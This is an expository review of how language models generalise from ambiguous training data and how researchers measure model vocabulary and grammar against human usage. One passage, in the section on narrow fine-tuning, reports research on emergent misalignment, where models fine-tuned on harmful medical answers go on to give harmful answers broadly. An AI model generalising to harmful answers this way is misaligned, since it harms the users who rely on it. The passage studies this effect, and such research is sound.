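In a second task, the networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. Every ordinary recurrent network that had learned the task made the verb agree with the nearest noun ("yaks swim"), even the designs that had favoured the main-verb rule for questions. Only a network whose structure followed each sentence's correct grammatical tree generalised according to the English rules on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation from text alone might require this kind of built-in structure.

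### The mix of training data

Later work on transformers has weakened that conclusion. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) write in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that early studies found transformers also used word position rather than grammatical structure. But in 2023, Murty and colleagues found that a transformer could switch to using structure if training continued long after its accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences had levelled off.

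Qin's team then showed how much depends on the data. They kept the question examples ambiguous and varied only the sentences that the model had to copy. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb (centre embedding), as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In the others, any extra clause came at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

They trained a small transformer from 50 random seeds on each version of the data. All the models reached 100% accuracy on new questions of the kind seen in training. Without centre-embedded sentences to copy, none of the 50 models learned the main-verb rule. When all the sentences to copy were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured it. Examples from a different task, which contained no questions, therefore largely determined how the models formed questions. Someone could search every training example of the affected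 construction and still miss the cause of a deviation.

Network design still matters, because most of McCoy's recurrent networks learned the first-auxiliary rule even though they had also copied centre-embedded sentences.

Mixed data made the outcome unpredictable. In some runs, accuracy on the deciding cases swung up and down throughout training, even though accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady. The other runs settled at either 0% or 100% on the deciding cases. When about 10% of the sentences to copy favoured the first-auxiliary rule, some of the settled runs learned one rule and some learned the other. An average over seeds would be misleading here, since a mean of 50% could come from models that each follow one rule without exception.

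The variety of sentence structures among the centre-embedded sentences had a separate effect. With fewer than 5 structures, the models applied the main-verb rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably generalised the rule.

If this carries over to large models, a deviation that comes from a lopsided or uniform body of text should reappear after retraining on the same text. Where the text supports both generalisations, changing the seed or stopping the same run a little earlier might remove the deviation. Qin and colleagues warn that their results, from an artificial grammar with 72 words, may not hold at larger scale. Web text surely contains enough centre-embedded questions to teach a chatbot the main-verb rule, so the experiment is more useful as a guide to rarer patterns that web text leaves ambiguous.

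### Architecture

To compare modern architectures, Mészáros and colleagues extended the experiment with a's and b's to six artificial languages and five types of network. Each language again combines two rules. They use the term "rule extrapolation" for when a model is given an opening that breaks one rule and continues it in a way that satisfies the other.

The table gives average accuracy over five seeds for three of the architectures. Mamba is a recent alternative to the transformer that does not use attention. "Chance" is the accuracy of a model that picks every symbol at random.

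| Language | Rule the model can still satisfy | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| a's, then as many b's | equal numbers | 15.4% | 37.6% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| equal runs of a's, b's and c's | equal numbers | 0.3% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| nested round and square brackets | square brackets match | 12.7% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 98.0% |

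No architecture did best on every language. The clearest comparison is between the LSTM and the transformer on nested brackets, where their test losses were almost the same (0.266 and 0.273). Both matched the square brackets at least 96% of the time after ordinary openings. After openings that broke the rule for round brackets, the transformer still matched the square brackets almost always, but the LSTM only about half the time.

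The transformer's 6.7% in the top row is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the transformer scored only 15.8% on ordinary openings. It apparently had not learned to track odd and even numbers, which transformers are known to struggle with. The scores also varied a lot between seeds, and they are somewhat inflated because Mészáros and colleagues selected the highest accuracies.

These results suggest that a deviation is more likely to survive retraining if the architecture stays the same. A developer who changes architecture could gain or lose deviations without a noticeable change in test loss. Most of today's chatbots use transformers, so they may share some biases. That could help explain why models from different companies have similar habits, although they also learn from much of the same text.

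### Forms that never occur

The rival rules discussed so far predict the training data equally well. But a rule can be compatible with every sentence in a corpus and still predict the corpus badly, because it also predicts sentences that never appear. English speakers say both "She gave the books to the library" and "She gave the library the books". They say "She donated the books to the library", but hardly ever "She donated the library the books". Children learn to avoid this last form even though few adults tell them it is wrong.

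A learner with a simplicity prior could do the same. Suppose rule A allows both patterns for every verb of giving and uses each half the time. Rule B adds an exception for "donate", which makes it 10 bits longer. The choice of pattern in each sentence like "donated the books to the library" has a probability of 1/2 under A and 1 under B. After ten such sentences the two rules are equally likely, and after 20 the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of B.

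In linguistics, statistical preemption is the idea that learners come to avoid a form when they repeatedly hear another used where it would have done just as well. A competing idea, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any pattern makes people reluctant to use it in new ones. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested both ideas on 14 language models with 120 English verbs.

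They measured how much less probable the unusual version of a sentence was than the usual one. In Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, the gap for verbs like "donate" was 2.41 bits per word, so each word was on average about a fifth as probable. For verbs like "give", it was 0.33 bits per word. The gaps correlated strongly (0.79) with people's judgements of the same verbs.

To separate the two explanations, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. The average gap was 2.36 bits for the verbs with a competitor and 0.91 for the others. If overall frequency were the cause, the two groups should have had similar gaps.

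Guo and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly by training GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, on extra sentences. Tripling the frequency of the usual form of ten verbs widened the gap by 0.73 bits, while tripling that of the unusual form narrowed it by only 0.29 bits. They had predicted this asymmetry from preemption, but they acknowledge another explanation. GPT-2's original training data already contained far more of the usual forms, so the extra sentences either reinforced a strong tendency or worked against it.

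Preemption limits underdetermination, since text can provide evidence against a rule without containing a counterexample. It also suggests looking for deviations in rare verbs, because a verb that appears only a few times gives a model little evidence about which forms to avoid, and the few examples may all come from one kind of writing. For "cable" and "telegraph", in the sense of sending a message, the models' gaps exceeded 1.5 bits, although people were almost evenly split between the two patterns. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the register of the texts in which these verbs occur. A deviation with a cause like that should recur in similar models trained on the same text, because they would learn from the same skewed examples.

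### Chance

Two training runs with the same data and architecture can produce different rules. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment on questions, one design of recurrent network followed the main-verb rule in between 17% and 90% of test cases, depending on the random seed.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is a well-known earlier demonstration that used ordinary English instead of an artificial grammar. The researchers trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, a language model from Google, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the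 first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, when guessing would have given 50%.

The lowest-scoring models appear to have relied on the shortcut of assuming that the second sentence follows from the first if it contains only words from the first. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that models with this shortcut and models without it lie in separate basins of the loss. Roughly, this means that the training loss rises on the way from one group's weights to the other's. That would make the shortcut hard to remove by continuing to train the same model, though a new training run might avoid it.

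Many of the mistakes recurred, however. All 100 models answered the same 526 of the 9,815 standard test items incorrectly, though some of those items arguably had incorrect labels. Changing the seed would probably not have fixed these 526 errors.

These models all shared one pretraining run. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025, *PolyPythias*) studied how much pretraining itself varies by carrying out 45 new runs of Pythia, an open family of models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the existing run for each size, they had ten runs per size, each with a different random seed. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed, apart from two unusual runs at the largest size.

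The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was about 0.5 by the end of training. On questions with four options, chosen about equally often, two models with that kappa give the same answer 62.5% of the time. So two runs with the same score can differ on more than a third of the questions, and a deviation found in one could be absent from the other without affecting the average.

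The few studies of larger models have found broadly similar results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between models with 1.3 billion parameters trained with eight different seeds, even though they saw the data in the same order. Some measures, including how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, were fairly stable.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mainly tests whether training on strings of matched brackets before ordinary text helps. Across three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the average score on a set of tasks varied by only 0.5 points. On a test of English grammar, the estimated effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so someone with a single run could have drawn the opposite conclusion. None of this work covers models of the size that companies sell.

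#### When runs diverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the Pythia runs to follow how models with different seeds become more or less alike. At many points in training, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions for the next token, and found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models do | Similarity between seeds |
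|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | give every token nearly the same probability | hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | learn how common each token is, ignoring context | rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | begin to use context | falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | get better at learning from patterns within the prompt | slowly recovers in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models were getting better at predicting text while becoming less alike. In the last phase, the larger models became similar again faster, and the smallest never really did.

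The models converged least on rare tokens. In contexts where the next token was rare, they ended up less alike than they had been before training, because untrained models agree by giving every token about the same probability. But under the same measure, they converged much better on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of".

A deviation in the use of a common function word is therefore more likely to reappear after retraining with a new seed than one involving a rare noun. This prediction is less certain for large models, which may converge better on rare words too. It also doesn't apply to every rare word. The name "Elara" is very rare in human fiction, but it recurs in stories by many separately trained models. A chance event in one training run can't explain that, so the cause is more likely something the models share, such as their data or the way companies train them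 into assistants.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on harmful answers to medical questions. The examples fit both the rule "give harmful answers about medicine" and the broader rule "give harmful answers". Researchers have found that models often generalise in the broader way, a result called emergent misalignment.

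The simplicity prior may explain why the model learns the broader rule, which is shorter and needs no exception for other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, which controls how much the weights are adjusted at each stage of training, to look for a solution that fitted the examples equally well but had less effect on other subjects. They found no strong example. This suggests that the broad change isn't an accident of one particular schedule, although their search may have missed a narrower solution.

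The change was broad but affected some test questions much more than others. Zhang and colleagues could predict this pattern from the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning (activations are the internal values a model computes while reading a prompt). They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions for the training and test prompts. It seems that the training examples alter something the model already uses for many subjects, and that what the model learned earlier affects how far the change spreads.

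If so, repeating the fine-tuning on the same starting model should lead to much the same broad change, even with a different learning schedule. Starting from another model could produce a different pattern across questions.

However, the effects of narrow training don't always spread. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on altered frequencies for ten verbs, the gap for other verbs changed by only 0.02 bits on average. GPT-2 had already learned from its pretraining text how each verb behaves, so the rule "prefer the usual form for all verbs" was not necessarily simpler for it to learn than a list of ten verbs.

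## Comparing a model's words and grammar with human usage

Nobody can yet predict from experiments on small networks which words or constructions a large commercial model will overuse, so researchers compare what the model writes with what people write. They collect text from both, matched by prompt and genre, count how often each word or construction appears, and express the difference as a ratio with an uncertainty interval. They then correct for the number of words tested and check the differences that remain on fresh text.

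### Matching, collecting and counting

If the model's texts and the human texts respond to different requests, their word frequencies will differ even where the underlying habits are the same. Even a small change in a request's wording can have this effect. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to "Name a gemstone", and 30% of the answers were "diamond". When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were "diamond". The people in the psychological study that Parikh used for comparison had responded to "a precious stone", so comparing their answers with the models' answers to the first prompt would have been misleading.

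In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) matched subject and genre by having models continue human texts. They took 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcasts and TV scripts to academic papers, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first chunk and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each model's continuation with the second chunk, the human author's own continuation.

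Having a model rewrite human texts keeps the subject even closer. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished 2,000 texts that people had posted on Reddit or in an archive of scientific papers before ChatGPT's release. In 87% of the comparisons, the original and the rewrite scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning, so a change of subject can't explain much of the difference in wording. However, the original sentences constrain the model, so rewrites are better evidence of what a model changes than of what it would write by itself.

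Discarding unusable outputs can bias the sample. Reinhart's team kept only the 8,290 of 12,000 texts for which all six models had produced a usable continuation. If the models refused violent or obscene passages more often than other passages, the discarded texts were probably among those where human and model wording would have differed most. The reported differences would then be too small.

Before counting, researchers have to remove text that isn't part of the writing. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, used "continuation" 52 times as often as people did, because its output sometimes began with a line introducing the continuation of the text. Human text also needs cleaning. For *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) removed strings such as "How to cite this article" from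 286,744 abstracts. Otherwise, if a journal started adding such a line one year, its authors' vocabulary would seem to have changed that year.

Researchers also have to decide what to count, such as whether "delve", "delves" and "delving" are one word or three. Counts of single words miss habits of phrasing, since a phrase can be very common without any of its words standing out. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives "one of the most" as an example, and reports that people vary their phrases much more than models do.

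### The rate ratio and its interval

Suppose a word occurs 100 times in 20 million words of human text and 80 times in 2 million words from a model. The human rate is 5 per million and the model's is 40 per million, so the rate ratio is 8. Another sample of the same size would give slightly different counts. If every use is independent of the others, the logarithm of a count has a variance of about 1 divided by the count. The variances of the two counts add up, so the standard error of the log ratio is

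$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{80}}=0.15$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the log ratio. Converted back to ordinary ratios, its ends are

$$8\times e^{-1.96\times 0.15}\approx 6.0 \quad\text{and}\quad 8\times e^{1.96\times 0.15}\approx 10.7$$

The standard error depends on the number of uses, not directly on the number of words. Even with unlimited model text, the interval would only narrow to between 6.6 and 9.7, because there would still be just 100 human uses. The formula fails for a word missing from one of the two sets, so Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, add 0.5 to every count.

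The interval of 6 to 10.7 is too narrow because uses of a word aren't independent. A story that mentions a lighthouse once will probably mention it again. Suppose the word appears four times in every document that contains it. The 100 human uses then come from 25 documents and the model's 80 uses from 20. If we count each document as one independent event, the standard error doubles to 0.30 and the interval widens to between 4.4 and 14.4.

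Reinhart and colleagues found an extreme case in which the base version of Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. The simple formula would count those repetitions as 308 independent pieces of evidence rather than one.

A common remedy is to draw whole documents at random from each set, with replacement, until each sample has as many documents as the original set, and then recompute the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form an interval that allows for clustering. If the model wrote several texts for each prompt, the tester should draw prompts instead, keeping all the texts for each one together, because texts written for the same prompt also resemble one another. Counting the documents that contain the word at least once, as Kobak's team did, is simpler still, but it treats a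 text that contains "delve" once the same as one that contains it ten times.

### Testing thousands of words

A difference is usually called significant if its p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large when the two sources don't really differ, is below 5%. Someone who tests 10,000 words at this level should expect about 500 false alarms even if the model writes exactly as people do. A stricter threshold only partly solves this. For example, a word that appears 1,000 times in the 20 million human words and 130 times in the 2 million model words has 1.3 times the human rate in the model's text, with a p-value of about 0.5%. That looks convincing if it is the only word tested, but among 10,000 words chance would produce about 50 results at least as extreme.

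The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 10,000 words would need a p-value below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many small real differences. The invented word with a ratio of 8 passes easily, even with the wider interval.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the words that pass. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by 10,000, and keeps every word up to that point. If 800 words pass, on average no more than about 40 should be false alarms. That error rate is acceptable for a list of words to test further.

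Both corrections deal only with chance, and they are no help if the comparison itself is unfair. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for a tendency to share rare answers, controlling the false discovery rate at 5%. The first test flagged 259 pairs. But two models that both tend to avoid the commonest answer will share rare ones more often for that reason alone. A test that allowed for this flagged 515 pairs. When Parikh also allowed for how far each model tends to stray from the common answers, no pairs were left. (This doesn't show that no two models are alike, since 96 questions are too few to say much about one pair. When Parikh pooled the pairs by model family, related models did share particular rare answers.)

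Words that pass still need checking on fresh text. Those at the top of a list of 10,000 are there partly by luck, so their ratios will usually be smaller in a new sample, and the new ratios are the ones to report. Ideally, the new text should also come from a different source, in case the first was unusual. Reinhart and colleagues repeated their comparison on texts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which other linguists had compiled.

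### Excess vocabulary in biomedical abstracts

Kobak and colleagues compiled the best-known list of words that models overuse without prompting any model. They searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They took the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare the number of deaths during an epidemic with the number expected without it.

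For each of 26,657 words, they computed the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it, $p$. They estimated the share to expect without chatbots, $q$, by extending the change from 2021 to 2022 for two more years:

$$q = p_{2022} + 2\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\,0)$$

The expected frequency of a declining word therefore stays at its 2022 level, which makes the estimate of the excess cautious. The ratio $p/q$ is useful for finding excess use of rare words, and the gap $p-q$ for common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was unremarkable, but it appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts.

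Kobak's team addressed the problem of multiple testing by repeating the analysis for every year from 2013. Between 2013 and 2019, no word had a gap of more than one percentage point. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 190 words exceeded the thresholds, compared with 454 in 2024. The pandemic words were almost all related to content, such as "remdesivir", while those of 2024 were almost all related to style. Of the 379 style words, 66% were verbs and 14% adjectives. This comparison is more persuasive than a p-value because it shows how much scientific vocabulary shifts in years without chatbots.

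The extra 5.2% of abstracts containing "potential" implies that models had processed at least 5.2% of all the abstracts, provided nothing else made the word more popular. Combining words raises this minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%. Other researchers often cite the average, 13.5%.

Unlike most comparisons, this design doesn't require the researcher to guess how people prompt chatbots. But it finds only the words that scientists left in. The estimated minimum share of chatbot-assisted abstracts was about 5% for Britain and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use chatbots just as much but be better at deleting unnatural words. The design also doesn't separate one model from another. It is a good source of candidate words, but testing whether a particular model overuses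 "underscores" requires prompting that model and counting.

### Grammatical profiles

Grammar is harder to count than vocabulary, but less dependent on subject matter. Reinhart and colleagues used 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to describe differences between genres. Software tags each text and counts the features. For each feature, the team ran a paired test comparing each model's continuations with the matching human chunks, and applied a Bonferroni correction.

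The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Leaning on the rail*, she waited" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he came* surprised us" | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "calm and patient" | 1.9 |
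| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken" | about 0.5 |

Apart from the low rate of passives, these features are typical of dense, noun-heavy prose, which the models wrote even when continuing informal speech. The larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 had similar profiles. The base versions of Llama 3 were close to the human rates, which suggests that the differences come from post-training.

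Reinhart's team also found that GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did. The word appeared in 23% of its outputs, so the excess didn't come mostly from a single document, as it did for "Deborah". GPT-4o used such words across genres. A rate ratio computed on fiction alone would understate how odd the habit is in a news story, because "tapestry" would be unremarkable in a novel.

With thousands of texts, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so their size must be judged against a standard. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average difference between model and human text by the standard error of the difference between two consecutive chunks of human text, which accounts for how much people's style varies from one passage to the next. The benchmark also counts model text as a failed imitation if it is much more uniform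 than human text, a difference that comparing averages would miss.

The profile didn't carry over to every setting. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human text from one model's text by grammar alone. These typically reached 93–98% accuracy, even when trained on one of the two collections and tested on the other. Accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, an older model, where the classifiers trained on Llama's base versions did no better than guessing. A grammatical profile therefore describes particular models in particular genres. All these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may well have different profiles.

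Editing experiments show similar differences. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), model-written essays contained about half as many pronouns as people's essays, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. When models made only minimal edits to human essays, the number of adjectives still rose by 40–87% and pronouns fell by 31–56%. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Fewer pronouns means fewer first-person accounts of experience, so the edits can change the kind of argument an essay makes as well as its style.

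A list of 66 features also leaves out patterns that span several words. One way to find these is to replace each word with its part of speech and look for repeated sequences, such as determiner–adjective–noun–preposition. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text* (2025) cites Shaib and colleagues, who found that models repeat such sequences more than people do.

### One-word answers

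Long texts differ in many ways at once, so Parikh asked models for a single word. The prompts named 96 categories, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and each of the 105 models answered each prompt up to eight times. Several of the models were released in autumn 2026.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When the prompt just asked for a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The instruction to answer in one word doesn't seem to explain this repetition, because "oak" was also the first tree named in 95% of replies without that instruction.

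Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with answers recorded from American undergraduates around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students' first responses. Only 31% of the students said "oak" first when asked for a tree. The models almost never gave second choices such as "orange", which made up 14% of the students' fruits but only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

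Unlike the models, the students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first. Pooling is also a problem because it counts each student once and each model up to eight times. Parikh therefore gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The gap grew slightly, to 75% against 34%. Nearly all the models' votes (92%) went to answers that at least one student had also given, so the models deviate in how often they choose ordinary answers.

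Word frequency alone does not explain the models' choice of answers. The winning answer was the one used most often in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th of 122 by frequency. Sampling from the same answers in proportion to their frequency would have produced the winning answer 12% of the time on average, compared with the actual 63%.

Parikh also scored each model by how improbable its answers were, given all the other models' answers. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had the most unusual answers and Claude Opus 4.5 the most conventional. The score measures deviation from other models, not from human usage. If most models always say "oak" where people's answers vary, a model that sometimes says "maple" will score as unusual, even though its answers may be closer to people's.

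The census covers only isolated choices in English and does not measure tone or sentence structure. The students are also a narrow baseline. When asked to name a country, 66% of them named the United States, while the models named it in only two of 820 answers. That difference is probably due more to where the students lived than to a deviation in the models.

### Slang

*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared human slang, taken from 9,115 entries in the Online Slang Dictionary, with 58,197 slang usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Each generated usage consisted of a term, a definition and an example sentence. Some prompts supplied a meaning from the dictionary, and others left the meaning open. The prompts also required either a new word, an existing word with a new sense, or allowed both.

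The models coined new words much more often than they gave existing words new senses when they could do either, whereas the dictionary is more evenly divided between the two. GPT-4o's coinages were also more elaborate, with an average of 2.4 meaningful parts when it worked from dictionary definitions and 2.6 when it didn't, compared with 2.0 for coinages in the dictionary. Llama's averaged 1.7. Definitions in the dictionary were often about sex, money and people, while GPT-4o's were about energy, excitement and smiles.

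The preference for new words is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts asked for novel slang, which encourages coining words, whereas a dictionary records terms that caught on, whether or not their inventors were trying to be original. A fairer test would give people the same instructions. The difference in topics is probably real, though Wu and Sun suspect that it comes from companies' efforts to keep chatbots inoffensive. They also removed duplicates while collecting the models' slang, which made the collection more varied, but it can't be used to measure how often a model repeats the same terms.

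### Finding differences that nobody listed beforehand

All these comparisons require someone to decide what to count. A tester can instead compute an overall score of how similar two sets of texts are, such as the well-known MAUVE. However, *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that MAUVE relies on a model's internal representations, which people can't interpret. A low score shows that the texts differ but not how they differ.

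Another approach has a language model read samples from both sets and propose descriptions of how they differ, such as "ends with a moral" or "addresses the reader directly". A second model then judges which descriptions apply to each text in a held-out set. The tester keeps the descriptions that apply significantly more often to one set than the other, after correcting for the number tried.

*VibeCheck* (2024) applies this idea to pairs of models. In its standard set-up, a language model proposes descriptions in three rounds, with 20 samples in each. A statistical procedure then picks the ten descriptions that best identify which model wrote an answer. *VibeCheck* tests on held-out prompts whether the judges agree about each description, whether the descriptions still identify the model, and whether they predict which answer people prefer. The same method works with human text in place of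 one model.

The method is good at naming differences of tone that no word list would capture, but poor at finding rare differences. If a habit appears in 1% of answers and the three rounds use 60 different samples, there is a 55% chance that none of them contains it. The lighthouse would be easy to spot, but a strange use of one uncommon verb would not. The models that propose and judge differences may also share the habit under investigation. A judge that writes "tapestry" in every fourth text may not flag the word, so human readers should check a sample of its decisions.

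Testers can use sparse autoencoders to avoid guessing from a small sample. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as legal language or expressions of regret. To compare two sets of texts, the tester runs both through the same model and records which features are active in each document. The tester then follows the same procedure as for words, calculating a ratio for each feature with an interval that allows for clustering, and correcting for what may be tens of thousands of tests.

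This method covers every document, so it can find rarer patterns than a proposer that reads 60. However, someone still has to interpret each feature, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly, and may get it wrong. The method will also miss any pattern that has no feature of its own in the dictionary. The features reflect the reading model's distinctions, which may not include the one that human readers would notice first.

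### The moving baseline

The human writing used for comparison is changing as well. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used the excess words from the earlier study to analyse about 1.2 million full papers. They estimated that 89% of the papers from December 2025 contained some text that a model had written or edited, compared with 68% of abstracts.

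The earlier minimum of 13.5% was for abstracts from 2024, and growing use of chatbots since then explains much of the difference between it and the 68%. The rest comes from an improvement in method, which raises the figure for the 2024 abstracts to 31%. Suppose that a share $p$ of purely human documents contains a marker word, and that the observed share is $q$. Even if every document that a model had processed contained the word, the processed share $\beta$ would have to satisfy

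$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, $q$ was 0.50 and $p$ was 0.33, so models had processed at least 25% of those abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues then combined marker words until nearly every processed document should contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true share. The weak point is $p$, which they estimated by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. They acknowledge that this estimate becomes less reliable every year, because people may pick up the models' words or start avoiding them.

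Even a little model text in a baseline matters. If a model uses a word $R$ times as often as people do, and a share $c$ of the supposedly human text has the model's rate, the measured ratio is

$$\frac{R}{(1-c)+cR}$$

If models use a word eight times as often as people, a baseline that is 10% model text gives a measured ratio of 4.7, and one that is half model text gives 1.8. Papers that a model only edited would have a smaller effect. Still, a tester who used biomedical abstracts from 2025 as the human baseline could easily miss such a word.

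It is much harder to establish whether people have begun to use these words themselves. Written text can't show this, because a chatbot may have written it. Anderson and colleagues therefore studied unscripted speech, using 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers from before and after 2022. The transcripts totalled 22.1 million words and contained 20 of 34 words that earlier studies had linked to chatbots.

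Together, the 20 words became about 23% more frequent, a statistically significant increase. The researchers also counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". Their combined frequency rose by only about 3%, well within what chance could produce, so it is unlikely that the speakers had simply become more formal.

The evidence for individual words is much weaker. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) lists "delve", "meticulous", "boast" and "comprehend" as words that are becoming more common in everyday conversation. In the podcasts, only "boast" rose significantly. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words (about 32 uses before and 50 after). The formula for the rate ratio gives an interval of 0.9 to 2.3, so there may have been no increase. "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Anderson's team did not correct the results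 for individual words for multiple testing, and some speakers probably used the same word several times in an episode.

The overall increase could also have other causes. Podcasts about technology presumably talked more about AI after 2022, and "align" and "surpass", two of the words that rose significantly, come up in discussions of whether AI will share human goals or overtake people. The synonyms don't control for this. The collection has equal numbers of episodes but not of words, and the Lex Fridman podcast's share of the words grew from about 21% to 31%. This may explain part of the change if its guests talk differently from those on the other shows. Comparing two periods also can't show whether a word was already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

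Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the change or it is ordinary language change. Their data don't include how much each speaker had used a chatbot or read its output. A study that recorded this and followed the same people over time could check whether speech changed more in those with more exposure. An experiment could give stronger evidence by randomly assigning people to work with a chatbot that overuses certain words or with one that doesn't, and then recording their conversations with other people.

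## Testing whether a word means the same to a model as to people

A model could use the word "enthusiastic" just as people do, yet make things up when asked for an enthusiastic article. Word counts wouldn't reveal this. To measure a word's operational semantics, or how it changes the model's output, a tester runs the same request many times with and without the word and compares the results. The tester must then check whether people would have expected the difference.

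Testing every word for every possible effect soon becomes impractical. A list of 132 adjectives gives 17,292 questions of the form "Does asking for witty text make it more insulting?", and answering each one takes perhaps 100 prompts. It helps to have a quick way to find the pairs of adjectives most likely to cause trouble.

### The thesaurus error detector

*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces the thesaurus error detector (TED), which compares a thesaurus of phrases that have similar effects on a model with one of phrases that people expect to have similar effects. Where the two differ, the researchers check the model's behaviour on real prompts.

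To build the model's thesaurus, the researchers had the model answer 100 ethical questions, such as why it is okay for a company to test its products on animals. The model then edited each answer to fit a phrase as closely as possible, producing, for example, 100 enthusiastic answers. The researchers then took a plain editing prompt that didn't mention enthusiasm and calculated which small change to it would have made the enthusiastic answer more likely.

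They could do this because a model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. The calculation is a gradient:

$$v_w=\nabla_{e}\,\log P(o_w\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the plain prompt, $o_w$ is the answer edited to fit the phrase $w$, and $e$ is the embedding of one token in the plain prompt (the word "Edit"). Each entry of the vector $v_w$ measures how fast the log probability of the edited answer rises as the corresponding entry of $e$ increases. Averaging over the 100 questions removes much of what is specific to any one topic.

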